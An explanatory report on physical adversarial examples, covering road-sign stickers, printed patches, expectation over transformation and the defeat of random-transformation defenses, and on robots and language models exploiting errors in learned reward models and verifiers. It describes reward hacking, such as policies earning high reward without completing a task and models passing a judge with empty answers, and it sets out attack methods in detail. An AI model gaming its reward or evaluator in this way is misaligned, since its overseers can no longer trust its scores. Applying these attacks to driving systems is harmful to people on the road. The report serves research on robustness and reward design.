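# Physical adversarial examples and what they show about robots trained on learned rewards

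## What an attacker controls and what a robot controls

An adversarial example is an input optimized to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. Research began with digital images, where an attacker can alter every pixel, and later moved to physical objects photographed by a camera, such as printed pictures, stickers on road signs and 3D-printed objects. A related problem arises when a robot is trained with a reward model that scores camera images. Training pushes the score up, and one way to raise it is to find inputs that the model mistakenly scores too highly. But the robot can't edit pixels directly; it can only move its own body and the objects it can reach. The question is whether those movements alone can produce images that the reward model gets wrong.

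The same question comes up for language models. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) surveys automatic verifiers, the programs or models that mark a language model's answers during training, and concludes that the model in training can exploit a systematic error only if it can produce the input that triggers it. In one experiment it covers, 88 percent of the answers that a judge model wrongly passed were empty, and training collapsed in 5 of 10 runs. Any language model can give an empty answer, so triggering this error took no skill. A robot has much less direct control over the input to the model that scores it.

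### The two problems

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. The standard illustration, reproduced in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), is a photograph of a panda. Add a faint computed pattern and the classifier's answer changes to "gibbon". The pattern is so faint that an ordinary 8-bit image file could not store it. It comes from the fast gradient sign method, which Akhtar and Mian (2018), in *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, write as

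ρ = ε · sign(∇J(θ, I, ℓ))

Here, I is the clean image, ℓ is its correct label, θ represents the classifier's parameters, J measures the classifier's error, and ρ is the pattern to add. The gradient ∇J gives the direction in which a small change to each pixel raises the error. The sign function keeps only that direction, and ε limits how much any pixel can change.

A policy is the learned rule that turns a robot's observations into actions. In one task in *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the policy has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy so that it collects more reward. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) states the aim as maximizing the expected value of Σ γᵗ rₜ, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less.

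The formula assumes a reward, but on a physical robot someone has to supply it. A simulator can compute a ground-truth reward from the position of the drawer. In a laboratory, people have mostly labelled episodes by hand or written brittle rules. A learned reward model replaces both with a network that scores how well the robot did the task, here from camera images. Lee and colleagues built one that takes the instruction and a video of a whole episode and returns a progress score from 1 to 5. Training a real robot with it gave results much closer to those from human-provided rewards than training with an off-the-shelf model did. In their simulated tasks, reward models that were more accurate on held-out episodes also produced better policies, with a correlation of 0.83.

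Learned rewards work, and their average accuracy matters, but particular errors are a worry, above all false positives. These are failed executions that the reward model scores as successes or near-successes. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a policy trained on a nut-assembly task with only the scores of a vision-language model (a network that takes images and text together) as its reward. The predicted reward rose during training, but the policy never completed the task. So a policy can produce at least some false positives.

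### From control to score

An attacker fooling a classifier and a robot exploiting a reward model go through the same steps. Each sets something it controls, such as the ink on a sticker or the joint angles of an arm. This changes the scene, which is the physical arrangement of things in front of the camera. The viewing conditions (camera position, distance, lighting, sensor noise and anything else that affects how a scene becomes an image) then determine what image the scene produces. Finally, the model turns one or more images into a label or a score.

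| | What it controls | Where it enters the chain | What lies between its choice and the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital attacker | Pixel values | The image | The model alone |
| Sticker attacker | Colours and shape of a printed surface | The scene | Printer, viewing conditions, model |
| Robot | Movement commands | The scene, by way of its motors | Actuation noise, contact between objects, viewing conditions, model |

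A digital attacker can alter a robot's camera images directly, before they reach the network. *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (2026) describes two such attacks on networks that turn camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. One alters the whole image but limits how much each pixel can change, and the other alters only a local patch. Only the patch has an obvious physical counterpart, since nobody can reprint everything a camera sees.

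The sticker attacker has fine control over a small surface but not over the conditions in which the camera will view it. A robot has much coarser control and can't print a pattern, but it can hide one object behind another, push things together or stop halfway, and it gets thousands of attempts. It also partly controls the viewing conditions. Some of the robots that Lee and colleagues scored carry the camera on their body. Even with a fixed camera, a policy determines where the arm appears in the image, as with the simulated gripper that only seemed to grasp an object because of where it was in the camera's line of sight.

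When an attacker adds a faint pattern to a picture of a panda, the correct label is still "panda". Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, explains that researchers study small changes largely because the altered image keeps the clean image's label, so nobody has to label it again. A robot's actions, however, change the correct score as well as the image. If its task is to open a drawer and the drawer opens, a high score is right. Telling exploitation from real progress therefore requires a ground-truth reward or a person checking.

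Until 2016, researchers generally assumed that an attacker could feed altered image files straight into the classifier. That year, Alexey Kurakin and colleagues tested what happens when the attacker can alter only what the camera sees. They printed adversarial images, photographed the prints with a phone and gave the photographs to a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. The classifier still misclassified a large fraction of the photographs. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) note in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* that the conditions were narrow, since the print had to be right in front of the camera.

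A later repetition makes the result look even more fragile. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) followed Kurakin's set-up with a newer phone and capped the change at between 2 and 16 of the 255 brightness steps. When the patterns were computed without regard to the printer, the classifier labelled the photographs correctly. When the optimization accounted for the distortions of printing and photographing, accuracy on the photographs fell to zero in many cases, but the same patterns worked poorly as digital files. A faint pattern seems to need fitting to the particular process it will go through before it reaches the classifier. Expectation over transformation, introduced in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017), is meant to produce patterns that work under many conditions. It optimizes an attack for its average effect over a chosen distribution of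 viewing conditions.

### Knowledge and goals

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's internals, including its parameters, and can compute gradients, which the fast gradient sign method requires. With black-box access, the attacker lacks the internals, though authors define the term differently. For Wiyatno and colleagues, a black-box attacker can observe the model's outputs. Akhtar and Mian define a black-box attack as one made without knowledge of the model, and mention that some authors use "semi-black-box" when the attacker knows anything more. Goodfellow complains that usage is inconsistent and asks authors to specify how much access they allow, such as whether the attacker may send test inputs and whether it gets back only a class or probabilities too. The simplest convention is to call any attacker without access to gradients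 black-box, however many queries it makes.

By that convention, a policy in training is usually a black-box attacker that can make many queries. It receives scores for what it did but no gradient of the reward model, so it can't calculate which pixels to brighten and has to use trial and error. In the main experiments of Luo and colleagues, a single training run has 5,040 episodes.

The robot's policy also moves second. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that the order of moves matters a great deal. If the attacker has to commit first, the defender can collect the attacks and train on them. A reward model whose weights stay frozen while the policy learns can't be trained this way, so it keeps its errors and the policy adapts to them.

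An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer, while a targeted attack needs a specific one. In Goodfellow's example, an intruder facing a face-recognition lock must be mistaken for someone with access, because being mistaken for a random stranger does not open the door. Reward exploitation is targeted in this sense, because the policy benefits only from errors that make its reward too high. A reward model that scores a success as a failure will slow learning, but it gives the policy nothing to exploit.

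In one respect, the robot is less restricted than most attackers in the literature. Gilmer and colleagues sort attacks by what the attacker may submit. In the strictest case, the attacker receives someone else's image and must change it so slightly that no human could notice. In the loosest, the attacker may submit any input. Training is normally close to the loosest case, because nothing in a learned reward requires a failed execution to look normal to a person watching. But physics restricts the policy to submitting images of reachable states, which are the arrangements of robot and objects that its actions can bring about.

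### Three kinds of reward-model error

How much that restriction helps depends on what sort of mistake the reward model makes.

In the panda image, a small pattern changes the classifier's answer while everything a person would care about stays the same. If a reward model has only errors of this kind, a robot arm seems poorly equipped to find them. It would have to produce a fine arrangement of light and dark by moving solid objects, with actuation noise in every movement, and the camera would have to preserve the result. The printing experiments show that even slight distortion can destroy such a pattern when nobody has designed it to survive.

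An *unfamiliar state* is one that the policy reaches outside the range of episodes the reward model learned from. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) write in *Robometer* that reward models are frequently queried on episodes far from their training data, including the failures a policy produces while exploring. They therefore train on failures, using a dataset of over a million episodes that includes many unsuccessful ones. They also create synthetic failures by running part of a successful video backwards, so that the model learns what it looks like when progress is undone. A robot needs no precision to reach an unfamiliar state and can get there through clumsiness. The reward model does not necessarily score such a state too high, and a low score is harmless in this respect.

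Another kind of error is *task confusion*, where the image is clear and ordinary and the error concerns what the instruction asked for. Luo and colleagues found that, in the drawer task, Liang and colleagues' model scored an execution that opened the upper drawer as highly as one that opened the middle drawer. They call this a wrong-object failure, in which the robot performs the requested action on an object the instruction did not name. This happened even though the reward model's training had addressed the problem. Liang and colleagues had paired videos with instructions from other tasks and set the progress target to zero, so that correct behaviour for the wrong task would get no reward. Lee and colleagues did something similar for their own model, keeping the video fixed and swapping in instructions that nearly matched what it showed. Perhaps two drawers in the same cabinet are harder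 to tell apart than many mismatched pairs. Physical limits offer no protection here, because a robot that can open one drawer can usually open the one above it.

Average accuracy will not necessarily reveal any of this. Gilmer and colleagues warn that failures under attack may not be obvious from the error rate on held-out data, and the same caution applies to the correlation of 0.83. It indicates that better reward models tend to train better policies, but not which mistakes remain or whether a policy can reach them.

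### Whether to call them all adversarial

Everyone agrees that the panda image is an adversarial example. People disagree about whether the term also applies to an unfamiliar state or a confused task, and that dispute combines two disagreements.

Definitions differ on whether an adversarial example must be close to a normal input. Wiyatno and colleagues require it to resemble a valid input to a human, and Akhtar and Mian define it as a modified version of a clean image. Goodfellow, who coined the term, rejects the requirement. He once photographed an apple in a mesh bag, and a state-of-the-art vision model tagged the picture only as "material". He counts the unaltered photograph as an adversarial example because he deliberately looked for a setting that would fool the model. *MagNet* (2017) excludes naturally occurring errors, partly because people would have to collect and label great numbers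 of natural images to find them. That objection is fair for attacks on image classifiers, but it is much weaker for a robot in training, which gathers episodes automatically and follows the high scores without anyone labelling anything.

The other disagreement is whether there has to be an adversary. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of language models, starts from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being useful once people optimize for it. It reserves "adversarial" for cases where the policy actively manipulates the measure, and describes them as unlikely in its experiments because the models were too weak for such strategies. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the safety research group FAR.AI, uses a much broader definition, in which the adversary may be "a relatively stupid optimization process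 like SGD" (stochastic gradient descent, the routine that adjusts a network's weights). *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also uses the word broadly. It describes training a language model to write responses that score high but lie outside the reward model's familiar range, and calls these responses adversarial examples although nobody perturbed anything.

For robots the broad usage is better, because a search for high scores can find the reward model's errors whether or not anything in the system has a strategy. But using one term for all three kinds of error can suggest that they have the same fix, and teaching a reward model to ignore faint patterns would not stop it from rewarding a robot that opens the wrong drawer. This report therefore uses "adversarial example" for small patterns, unfamiliar states and task confusion, and names the kind in each case. The definition still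 requires optimization. If an untrained policy opens the upper drawer by accident and scores well, that is only a false positive. It becomes an adversarial example if training then makes the mistake more common because it scores well.

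## How a printed attack is made to hold under changing views

A standard digital attack solves an optimization problem about a single image. Let x be the original image and x′ the altered one, each a list of pixel values between 0 and 1. To make a classifier answer with a chosen target class y*, the attacker solves

maximize log P(y* | x′), subject to ‖x′ − x‖ < ε

where P(y* | x′) is the probability that the classifier assigns to the target class when it receives x′, and ε limits how far the altered image may be from the original. An attacker with white-box access computes the gradient of the log-probability and follows it uphill in small steps.

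This objective depends only on the image x′. When the camera moves closer or the light changes, the classifier receives different pixel values, for which the attack was not optimized to produce the target class. Athalye (2017), in *Robust adversarial inputs*, altered a picture of a tabby cat so that an ImageNet classifier labelled it a desktop computer. Enlarging the picture by a factor of 1.002 made "tabby cat" the more probable label again.

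### The moving-camera argument

Athalye was replying to a paper from the week before, *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017), which argued that this fragility makes physical attacks mostly harmless to self-driving cars. A car approaching a stop sign sees it from many distances and angles. If an adversarial pattern works in only a small part of that range, the car will read most frames correctly, and a majority vote over recent frames will identify the sign.

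To test this, they altered photographs of stop signs with three standard attacks, allowing much larger changes than usual, and printed them on ordinary paper. They then photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres and measured the share of successful digital attacks that no longer worked. For one attack on YOLO, a popular detector (a network that finds and labels objects in a scene), that share rose from 32 percent at 0.5 metres to 86 percent at 1.5 metres. They also fixed larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it. In one run, the detector mistook the sign for a sports ball in two frames and identified it correctly in the rest.

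One weakness in the evidence is that at 1.5 metres the detector found only 28 percent of the unaltered printed signs, so an attack had little left to disrupt. Greater distance also did not always weaken the attacks. With one attack on a classifier, the share of attacks that stopped working fell from 70 percent at 0.5 metres to 22 percent at 1.5 metres. Lu and colleagues think this is because the pattern was coarser and so showed up better from further away. Each pattern seems to work best at a particular distance, which may be near or far.

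More importantly, all the patterns came from single-image attacks, so the tests could not show how a pattern designed for many views would perform. Lu and colleagues recognized this and left the question open. If nobody could make one that worked, they thought, adversarial examples might be a curiosity with little practical effect.

Within days, Athalye made an attack that worked under changing views, at least for a flat picture. Athalye optimized a picture of a cat for many random sizes at once, rather than for one, and the result fooled the classifier at every intended size. A second version also withstood random rotations, shifts and noise.

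### Averaging over views

Athalye and three colleagues turned this idea into expectation over transformation (EOT) in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. Let t be a transformation that takes what the attacker controls and produces what the classifier receives. One t might rotate a picture by ten degrees and darken it, and another might enlarge it and add noise. The attacker chooses a distribution T of such transformations to resemble the expected viewing conditions. The log-probability at a single image then becomes an average over views:

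E[log P(y* | t(x′))], with t drawn from T

Taking the logarithm gives the most weight to improvements in views where the attack is failing badly. Raising the target's probability in one view from 0.01 to 0.1 adds about 2.3 to the logarithm, while raising it from 0.5 to 1 adds only about 0.7. But the optimization still uses an average, which can be good even if the attack fails in some views.

The limit on visible change needs adjusting too. The original problem compares x′ with x directly. EOT compares t(x′) with t(x), the altered and unaltered versions in the same view, and averages the distance d between them. This matters when x is the colouring of a solid object, because what people notice is how the object looks and not how the flat file of colours looks. In practice, the method replaces the hard limit with a penalty, which gives the full objective:

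maximize E[log P(y* | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x))], with t drawn from T

The number λ sets how heavily the objective penalises visible change. Raising it makes the patterns fainter but less reliable at fooling the classifier. For d, the researchers used distance in LAB, a colour space in which equal distances look roughly equally large to a person. If T contains only the transformation that leaves an image unchanged, the objective reduces to the single-image problem, with a penalty in place of the limit.

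Nobody can compute the average over all views exactly. But the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

∇E[log P(y* | t(x′))] = E[∇ log P(y* | t(x′))]

The attacker therefore needs only a sample of views. At each step, the attacker draws a new set of transformations t from T, computes the gradient for each, averages the gradients and changes x′ a little in that direction. Any single estimate is noisy, but the errors tend to cancel over many steps. The gradient has to pass back through t as well as the classifier, so the transformations must be differentiable.

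The transformation t can be the rendering of a solid object. Here x is the object's texture, the pattern of colours on its surface, and the object's shape stays fixed. Each t puts the object in some pose and draws the picture a camera would take. For a given pose, every pixel in that picture is a weighted sum of texture pixels plus a constant, so t(x) = Mx + b. The matrix M records where each part of the texture lands in the image, and b supplies the rest, such as the background. This function is easy to differentiate, but each pose needs its own M and b. To save computation, the researchers took the average over 40 views at a time and reused up to 80 percent of them at the next step.

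For objects they meant to print, they added random lighting, camera noise and colour errors to T. The texture only had to work over a range of possible printer errors, so they did not try to predict the actual ones.

The 2017 results were for a standard ImageNet classifier and randomly chosen target classes. The fooling rate is the share of views that the classifier labeled as the target class.

| What they tested | Views of each | Fooling rate | Still labelled correctly |
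|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 altered images | 1,000 simulated | 96.4% (mean) | 0.9% |
| 200 simulated 3D objects | 100 simulated | 83.4% (mean) | 1.1% |
| Printed turtle, target "rifle" | 100 photographs | 82% | 2% |
| Printed baseball, target "espresso" | 100 photographs | 59% | 10% |

The classifier labelled every photograph of the unaltered turtle and baseball correctly. When it didn't give the altered versions the target label, it usually still misclassified them, often as something related to the target, such as "revolver" or "holster" for the turtle. The simulated objects covered 10 shapes with 20 target classes each, and some combinations had fooling rates far below the mean.

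The answer to the question Lu and colleagues left open was therefore yes, at least for a classifier. It is less clear how widely the result applies. Only two of the objects were physical, and the researchers chose the viewpoints by walking around them. The distribution T allowed any rotation but little change in distance, with the furthest camera position only 1.2 times as far away as the nearest. A car approaching a stop sign covers a much wider range of distances, and distance was the main point of the original objection.

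### Stickers on road signs

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, took on distance directly. They worked at about the same time as the group that made the turtle, and their method for altering a real stop sign also averages over views. With symbols changed slightly to avoid a clash with those above, it is

minimize λ‖m · δ‖ + N(δ) + E[J(f(xᵢ + Aᵢ(m · δ)), y*)]

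Here δ is the pattern of colour changes and xᵢ is one image of the sign. Aᵢ moves the pattern to match that image, so if the sign is tilted, the pattern tilts too. J measures how far the classifier's output f is from the target class y*. With the usual choice of J, minimizing it is the same as maximizing the log-probability of the target, so the last term has the same effect as the first term of EOT. The first term here penalizes large changes, as before.

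The mask m, which is new, equals 1 where the attacker may change the surface and 0 everywhere else, including the background. It also sets the pattern's shape, and the researchers chose shapes that resemble graffiti, which people are used to ignoring.

N(δ) is a printability term. For each colour in the pattern, it multiplies the distances from that colour to all the colours a printer can produce. If the printer can produce the colour, one of those distances is zero and so is the product. The optimization therefore tends towards colours the printer can reproduce.

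The images xᵢ include real photographs of signs at different distances, angles and light levels, along with synthetic changes such as random crops and brightness shifts. Eykholt and colleagues say that synthetic transformations alone can miss subtle physical effects. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, the turtle paper, replies that taking and preparing many photographs for each object is expensive, and that the method does not obviously extend from flat signs to solid objects. Each approach depends on how well its images represent the camera's actual views.

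In the laboratory, the researchers photographed a stop sign bearing black and white stickers from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet away. Their classifier, trained on 17 kinds of American road sign, classified it as "Speed Limit 45" every time. Some of the margins were narrow. From 5 feet away and 45 degrees to the side, the classifier gave the speed limit a probability of 0.37 and the stop sign 0.31. The researchers then drove towards the sign from about 250 feet, at up to 20 miles an hour, and checked every tenth frame of the video. The attack succeeded in 84.8 percent of those frames. At that rate, a majority vote over frames, which Lu and colleagues had relied on, would favour the wrong answer and so help the attacker.

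Other versions succeeded less often. Stickers arranged to look like graffiti lettering succeeded in two thirds of the laboratory photographs, and an attack on a second classifier succeeded in 80 percent.

In October 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues responded to an early version of this work in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. Eykholt and colleagues had cropped each image closely around the sign and resized it before classifying it. Lu and colleagues argued that this removes most of the effect of distance and slant, because distant and near signs come out much the same size. They ran the published images and videos through two ordinary detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, which don't require cropped images. Both detected the altered signs about as well as the real ones.

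They were also puzzled by the claim itself. An attack that works over a range of views needs an error that persists as two viewing angles and the distance change, and they saw no reason for a network's errors to be so orderly. They admitted that training on many views of the same objects might produce this pattern, but thought close cropping was the simpler explanation.

The cropping mattered, but it doesn't seem to explain everything. When Eykholt and colleagues switched to partly random crops that still contained most of the sign, the attack's success rate fell from 100 to 70 percent against the first classifier and from 80 to 60 percent against the second. Also, nobody had cropped the photographs of the turtle to cancel out its rotation.

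By December, three of the four critics had fooled a detector themselves. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) optimized a pattern over frames from 12 videos of a camera approaching stop signs. They needed very large changes. Their two milder patterns, printed on real signs, fooled Faster R-CNN only occasionally. A bright version of the most extreme pattern hid a sign in front of trees in 34 of 35 frames, whereas the detector had found an ordinary sign there in 29 of 35. The same pattern mostly failed at close range when the sign was against the sky.

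### Giving up concealment

Many of these attacks still try to keep the object looking more or less normal. Gilmer and colleagues doubt that this makes sense for road signs. They call the stickers "far from subtle" and argue that a vandal could more easily put a bag over the sign or knock it down.

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, drop the requirement altogether. Their attack is a printed patch that anyone can put next to an object, without altering the object itself. They choose the patch p by solving

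maximize E[log P(y* | A(p, x, l, t))]

where A pastes the patch into a background image x at location l after applying a transformation t, such as a rotation or a change of size. The average runs over backgrounds and locations as well as transformations, so the attacker doesn't need to know what scene the patch will end up in. There is no penalty on visible change. In their demonstration, a classifier looking at a banana on a table answered "banana" with 97 percent confidence. With the patch on the table too, it answered "toaster" with 99 percent.

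Brown and colleagues think the patch exploits the way classifiers learn. A photograph may contain several objects, but the training data gives it only one label, so the network learns to identify whatever stands out most. A patch can stand out more than any real object does. In their tests, the patch was much more effective than a picture of a real toaster of the same size.

A patch has to be considerably larger to work on an unfamiliar classifier, in any scene and at any location, than to cause some error in a single known image. For a known image of 32 by 32 pixels, changing one pixel is often enough. The printed patch sometimes worked on a commercial phone app that it was not designed for, but only if it filled a large part of the picture.

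An attacker may have little need to hide the patch. Brown and colleagues point out that many systems run without anyone checking their inputs, and that a person who noticed the patch might take it for art.

### A wider range needs a larger change

The attacks so far suggest that an attack must change an image or object more to work across a wider range of views. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* states that surviving rotations of up to 30 degrees takes a smaller change than surviving rotation, shifting and rescaling together. Its simulated 3D objects also needed changes about 100 times larger than its flat images did, measured by average colour distance per pixel. That comparison is rough, because the researchers set the penalty λ differently in the two experiments.

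A wider range of views generally requires a larger change. If an attacker wants to fool the classifier in *every* view in a set, any pattern that works for the whole set also works for any smaller set inside it, so adding views can increase the smallest change required but never reduce it. This need not hold for an average fooling rate, because adding easy views can raise the average.

The clearest evidence comes from Lu and colleagues, who altered a face in 60 video frames so that a detector would miss it, then applied the same pattern to 20 frames from a new video. The detector missed the face in all 60 original frames whether the change was small or large. In the new frames, it found the face in 16 of 20 when the change was small, but in only 1 of 20 when it was large. So a small change was enough to fool the detector on the views used to design it, but fooling it on most new views took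 a large one.

They suggest that two mechanisms may be at work. Tiny changes may add up numerically through the network, an effect that is easily disrupted. Large changes may instead trigger the network's ordinary pattern recognition, which has to tolerate changes of view to be useful. Their tests with simple image processing fit this idea. After they halved an image's resolution and restored it, the detector found the stop sign again in all 10 images that they had attacked one at a time. With a pattern optimized over many views, the same treatment recovered only 8 of 110 detections.

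An attack can be large without being finely detailed. In *Adversarial camera stickers*, Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019) put a mostly transparent sticker on the camera lens. A dot that close to the lens appears as a translucent blur, so they could not produce sharp detail, and they controlled only the colours and positions of up to ten dots. They still got the wrong label they wanted in about half of their video tests. Fine control over pixels therefore isn't essential to a physical attack, which supports comparing these attacks with what a robot can do by moving objects.

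At some point, widening the range makes an attack impossible. For example, if T replaces every pixel with a random value between 0 and 1, the classifier's input no longer depends on x′, so no choice of x′ can influence the answer. An attack can also fail if ε is too small for the range of views it has to cover.

The optimization can become difficult well before this extreme. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025), a study of traffic-sign classifiers, uses EOT but limits the range of transformations, with perspective changes of up to 35 degrees and lightness changes of up to 20 percent. Its stated reason is that overly complex transformations make it hard for the search to find a good pattern. A failed search therefore does not prove that no such pattern exists.

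A pattern can also succeed over the chosen range and fail outside it, since EOT guarantees nothing about views that T leaves out. In *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026), researchers printed and scanned 144,000 adversarial examples made for ballot-reading models, and found that the attacks that worked best digitally were not the most effective on paper. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) cites earlier research showing that a 3D renderer's accuracy largely determines how well attacks designed with it can work. Published success rates also depend on which views are tested. EOT remains a common method, but *AdvScene* (2026) observes that most studies still report results for a few separate distances or angles, which give little information about the views in between.

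### Why random transformations were not a secure defense

If zooming an image by a factor of 1.002 can undo an attack, a defender might zoom every image by a random amount before classifying it. Several research groups proposed defenses of this kind, and they looked strong against ordinary attacks.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, tested a defense that resized each image at random and padded it with a random border. Its designers had reported that the classifier kept 32.8 percent accuracy under their strongest attack. They had considered an attack that covered many more of the possible resizings and borders, but dismissed it as computationally impossible.

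But an attacker doesn't have to try every combination. EOT already handles random transformations, so the attacker can use the defender's transformations as T and estimate the gradient from a few samples at each step. Athalye and colleagues did this and cut the classifier's accuracy to zero, with changes of about 8 of 256 brightness steps. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten. The designers' own attack had used a small, fixed set of transformations and worked only for those, much as the faint face pattern fitted its 60 frames. *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) found that the defense also stopped helping networks that label every pixel of an image once the attack averaged over 10 random transformations at each step.

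Defenders can't simply make the transformations stronger, because the classifier still has to recognize ordinary images after they are transformed. Scrambling every pixel would stop all attacks but make the classifier useless. Defenders need a range of transformations wide enough to defeat every small pattern but narrow enough to leave real objects recognizable, and such a range may not exist.

In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) searched systematically for a strong random transformation defense. They combined 33 kinds of transformation, including blurring, noise and colour changes, and tuned the mixture to be as hard to attack as possible. On a set of ten ImageNet classes, the resulting classifier was 89 percent accurate on clean images and 71 percent accurate under a basic EOT attack. When they improved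 the attack's objective and optimizer, accuracy fell to 6 percent.

Sitawarin and colleagues attribute the difference to the variance of the gradients. When the gradients for different transformations point in very different directions, an average over a few samples is a poor estimate of the best overall direction, and a basic optimizer makes slow progress. Successful patterns still existed, but the tuned defense had made them harder to find. On a second set of smaller images, the basic attack was nearly as good as the improved one. Accuracy was 34 percent under the basic attack and 30 percent under the improved one.

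## From a fooled frame to a fooled system

A car's camera records a road sign dozens of times before the car passes it, and software combines those frames into one decision about whether a sign is there. A fooling rate such as the 84.8 percent that Eykholt and colleagues measured from a moving car is a percentage of single frames, so it doesn't show how often the attack would change the decision. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier research in which attacks made a detector fail more than 70 percent of the time without affecting the complete driving system.

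### Tests on commercial cars

At the NDSS security conference in 2025, Ningfei Wang and colleagues presented the first large-scale test of road-sign attacks on commercial cars. They used three published attacks that hide a sign from a detector. Outsiders can't access the network inside a commercial car, so the team built the attacks on two surrogates, models they could access, and hoped the patterns would also work on the cars. They tested the patterns on four car models, with three runs per test.

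Only 2 of the 30 combinations succeeded, or 6.67 percent. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6 percent, but research of this kind had generally used academic models, not real cars. The two successful combinations worked in all three runs. Three runs are few, since an attack that works 60 percent of the time would succeed in all three about one time in five. Still, the pattern looks more like attacks that work on one system and not on another than like weak attacks that occasionally succeed by chance.

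Poor transfer from the surrogates to the cars could explain most of this. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared several attacks on eight detectors. One older attack succeeded 98.6 percent of the time against the detector it was designed on, but only 0.5 to 20.4 percent of the time against the other seven. The tests used single images, so the drop can't have come from how a system combines frames.

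Wang's team also found a feature that would weaken a hiding attack even if the attack transferred well. In three of the four cars, once the system had recognized a sign, it continued to treat the sign as present when the camera no longer detected it. The team calls this spatial memorization. Ma and colleagues had to move the car away from the site after every run of their road tests to clear this memory.

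The success rate on the cars depends on both how well the pattern transfers and whether the car has memory. If a pattern doesn't transfer at all, the car reads the sign correctly the whole way and memory makes no difference. If it transfers partly, a few correct readings can be enough for the attack to fail on a car with memory. Comparing the car that had no memory with the other three would not separate the two effects, because different cars presumably run different networks.

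### Every segment or any segment

To work out the effect of memory alone, we can divide the approach to a sign into m time segments, each long enough for the system to register a sign. We assume for now that the attack works in each segment with the same probability x, independently of the other segments.

An attack that hides a real sign has to work in *every* segment, because one correct reading puts the sign into memory for the rest of the approach. The probabilities multiply, so the attack succeeds with probability

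xᵐ

An attack that makes a false sign appear needs *any* one segment, after which memory works in the attacker's favour. It fails only if it fails in all m segments, which has probability (1 − x)ᵐ. It therefore succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

With x = 0.5 and m = 5, both attacks work in half of the segments, but the hiding attack succeeds 3.1 percent of the time overall and the false sign 96.9 percent. The table also includes the majority vote that Lu and colleagues relied on in 2017, which treats both attacks alike.

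| Success in one segment | Hiding a sign, with memory | Either attack, with a majority vote | False sign, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.03% | 5.8% | 67.2% |
| 50% | 3.1% | 50% | 96.9% |
| 80% | 32.8% | 94.2% | 99.97% |

Over five segments, a hiding attack needs an x of about 0.87 to succeed even half the time. A false sign needs only 0.13.

When Wang's team rescored a white-box attack to take memory into account, its success rate fell from 56.8 to 6.6 percent. Transfer played no part in the fall, because the attacker already had the network. The new rate is close to the 5.9 percent that the formula gives for five independent segments at 56.8 percent each.

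Driving systems have a similar short memory for other cars and pedestrians, because tracking software links detections from frame to frame. In *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019) describe a recommended setting for a camera that takes 30 frames per second. The tracker starts following an object after 6 frames of steady detection and drops it only after 60 frames without detecting it. An attack must therefore fool about 60 frames in a row to erase a tracked object, which they say takes a success rate above 98 percent per frame. If the rate is exactly 98 percent and frames are independent, the chance of fooling a given run of 60 is about 30 percent.

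Creating a false object under these settings takes six frames in a row, which is stricter than the any-segment rule but far easier to meet than the condition for hiding an object. If the attack had an independent 50 percent chance of working in each frame, a run of six successes would occur within two seconds about 37 percent of the time, while a run of 60 would essentially never occur. *Adversarial Tracking* (2026) makes the same general point about current trackers, that detection errors need not become tracking errors, because the step that matches detections to existing tracks may reject inconsistent ones.

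### False signs

Ma and colleagues in effect tested the any-segment rule on the road. They designed patterns that look like graffiti or logos but that detectors classify as traffic signs. In a survey, 21 percent of people thought such a pattern contained the real sign, compared with 90 percent for a genuine one. The researchers then drove two production cars past the patterns, ten times in each scenario, without access to either car's network. An observer in the back seat counted a run as a success if the false speed limit or "Children Crossing" sign appeared on the car's display, and 97 percent of runs succeeded.

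In nighttime tests by Ma and colleagues, a false stop sign fooled a detector in only 47.8 percent of frames, mainly because the sign worked poorly from far away. They argue that a system with memory would still register the sign every time.

Showing a sign on a display is easier than stopping a car, though. In a driving simulator, the false stop sign stopped the vehicle in all 10 runs, while the earlier attacks tested for comparison never did. The detector recognized one of those earlier patterns, but only at short range, too late to affect the driving decision. A strict any-segment rule would have counted that pattern as a success.

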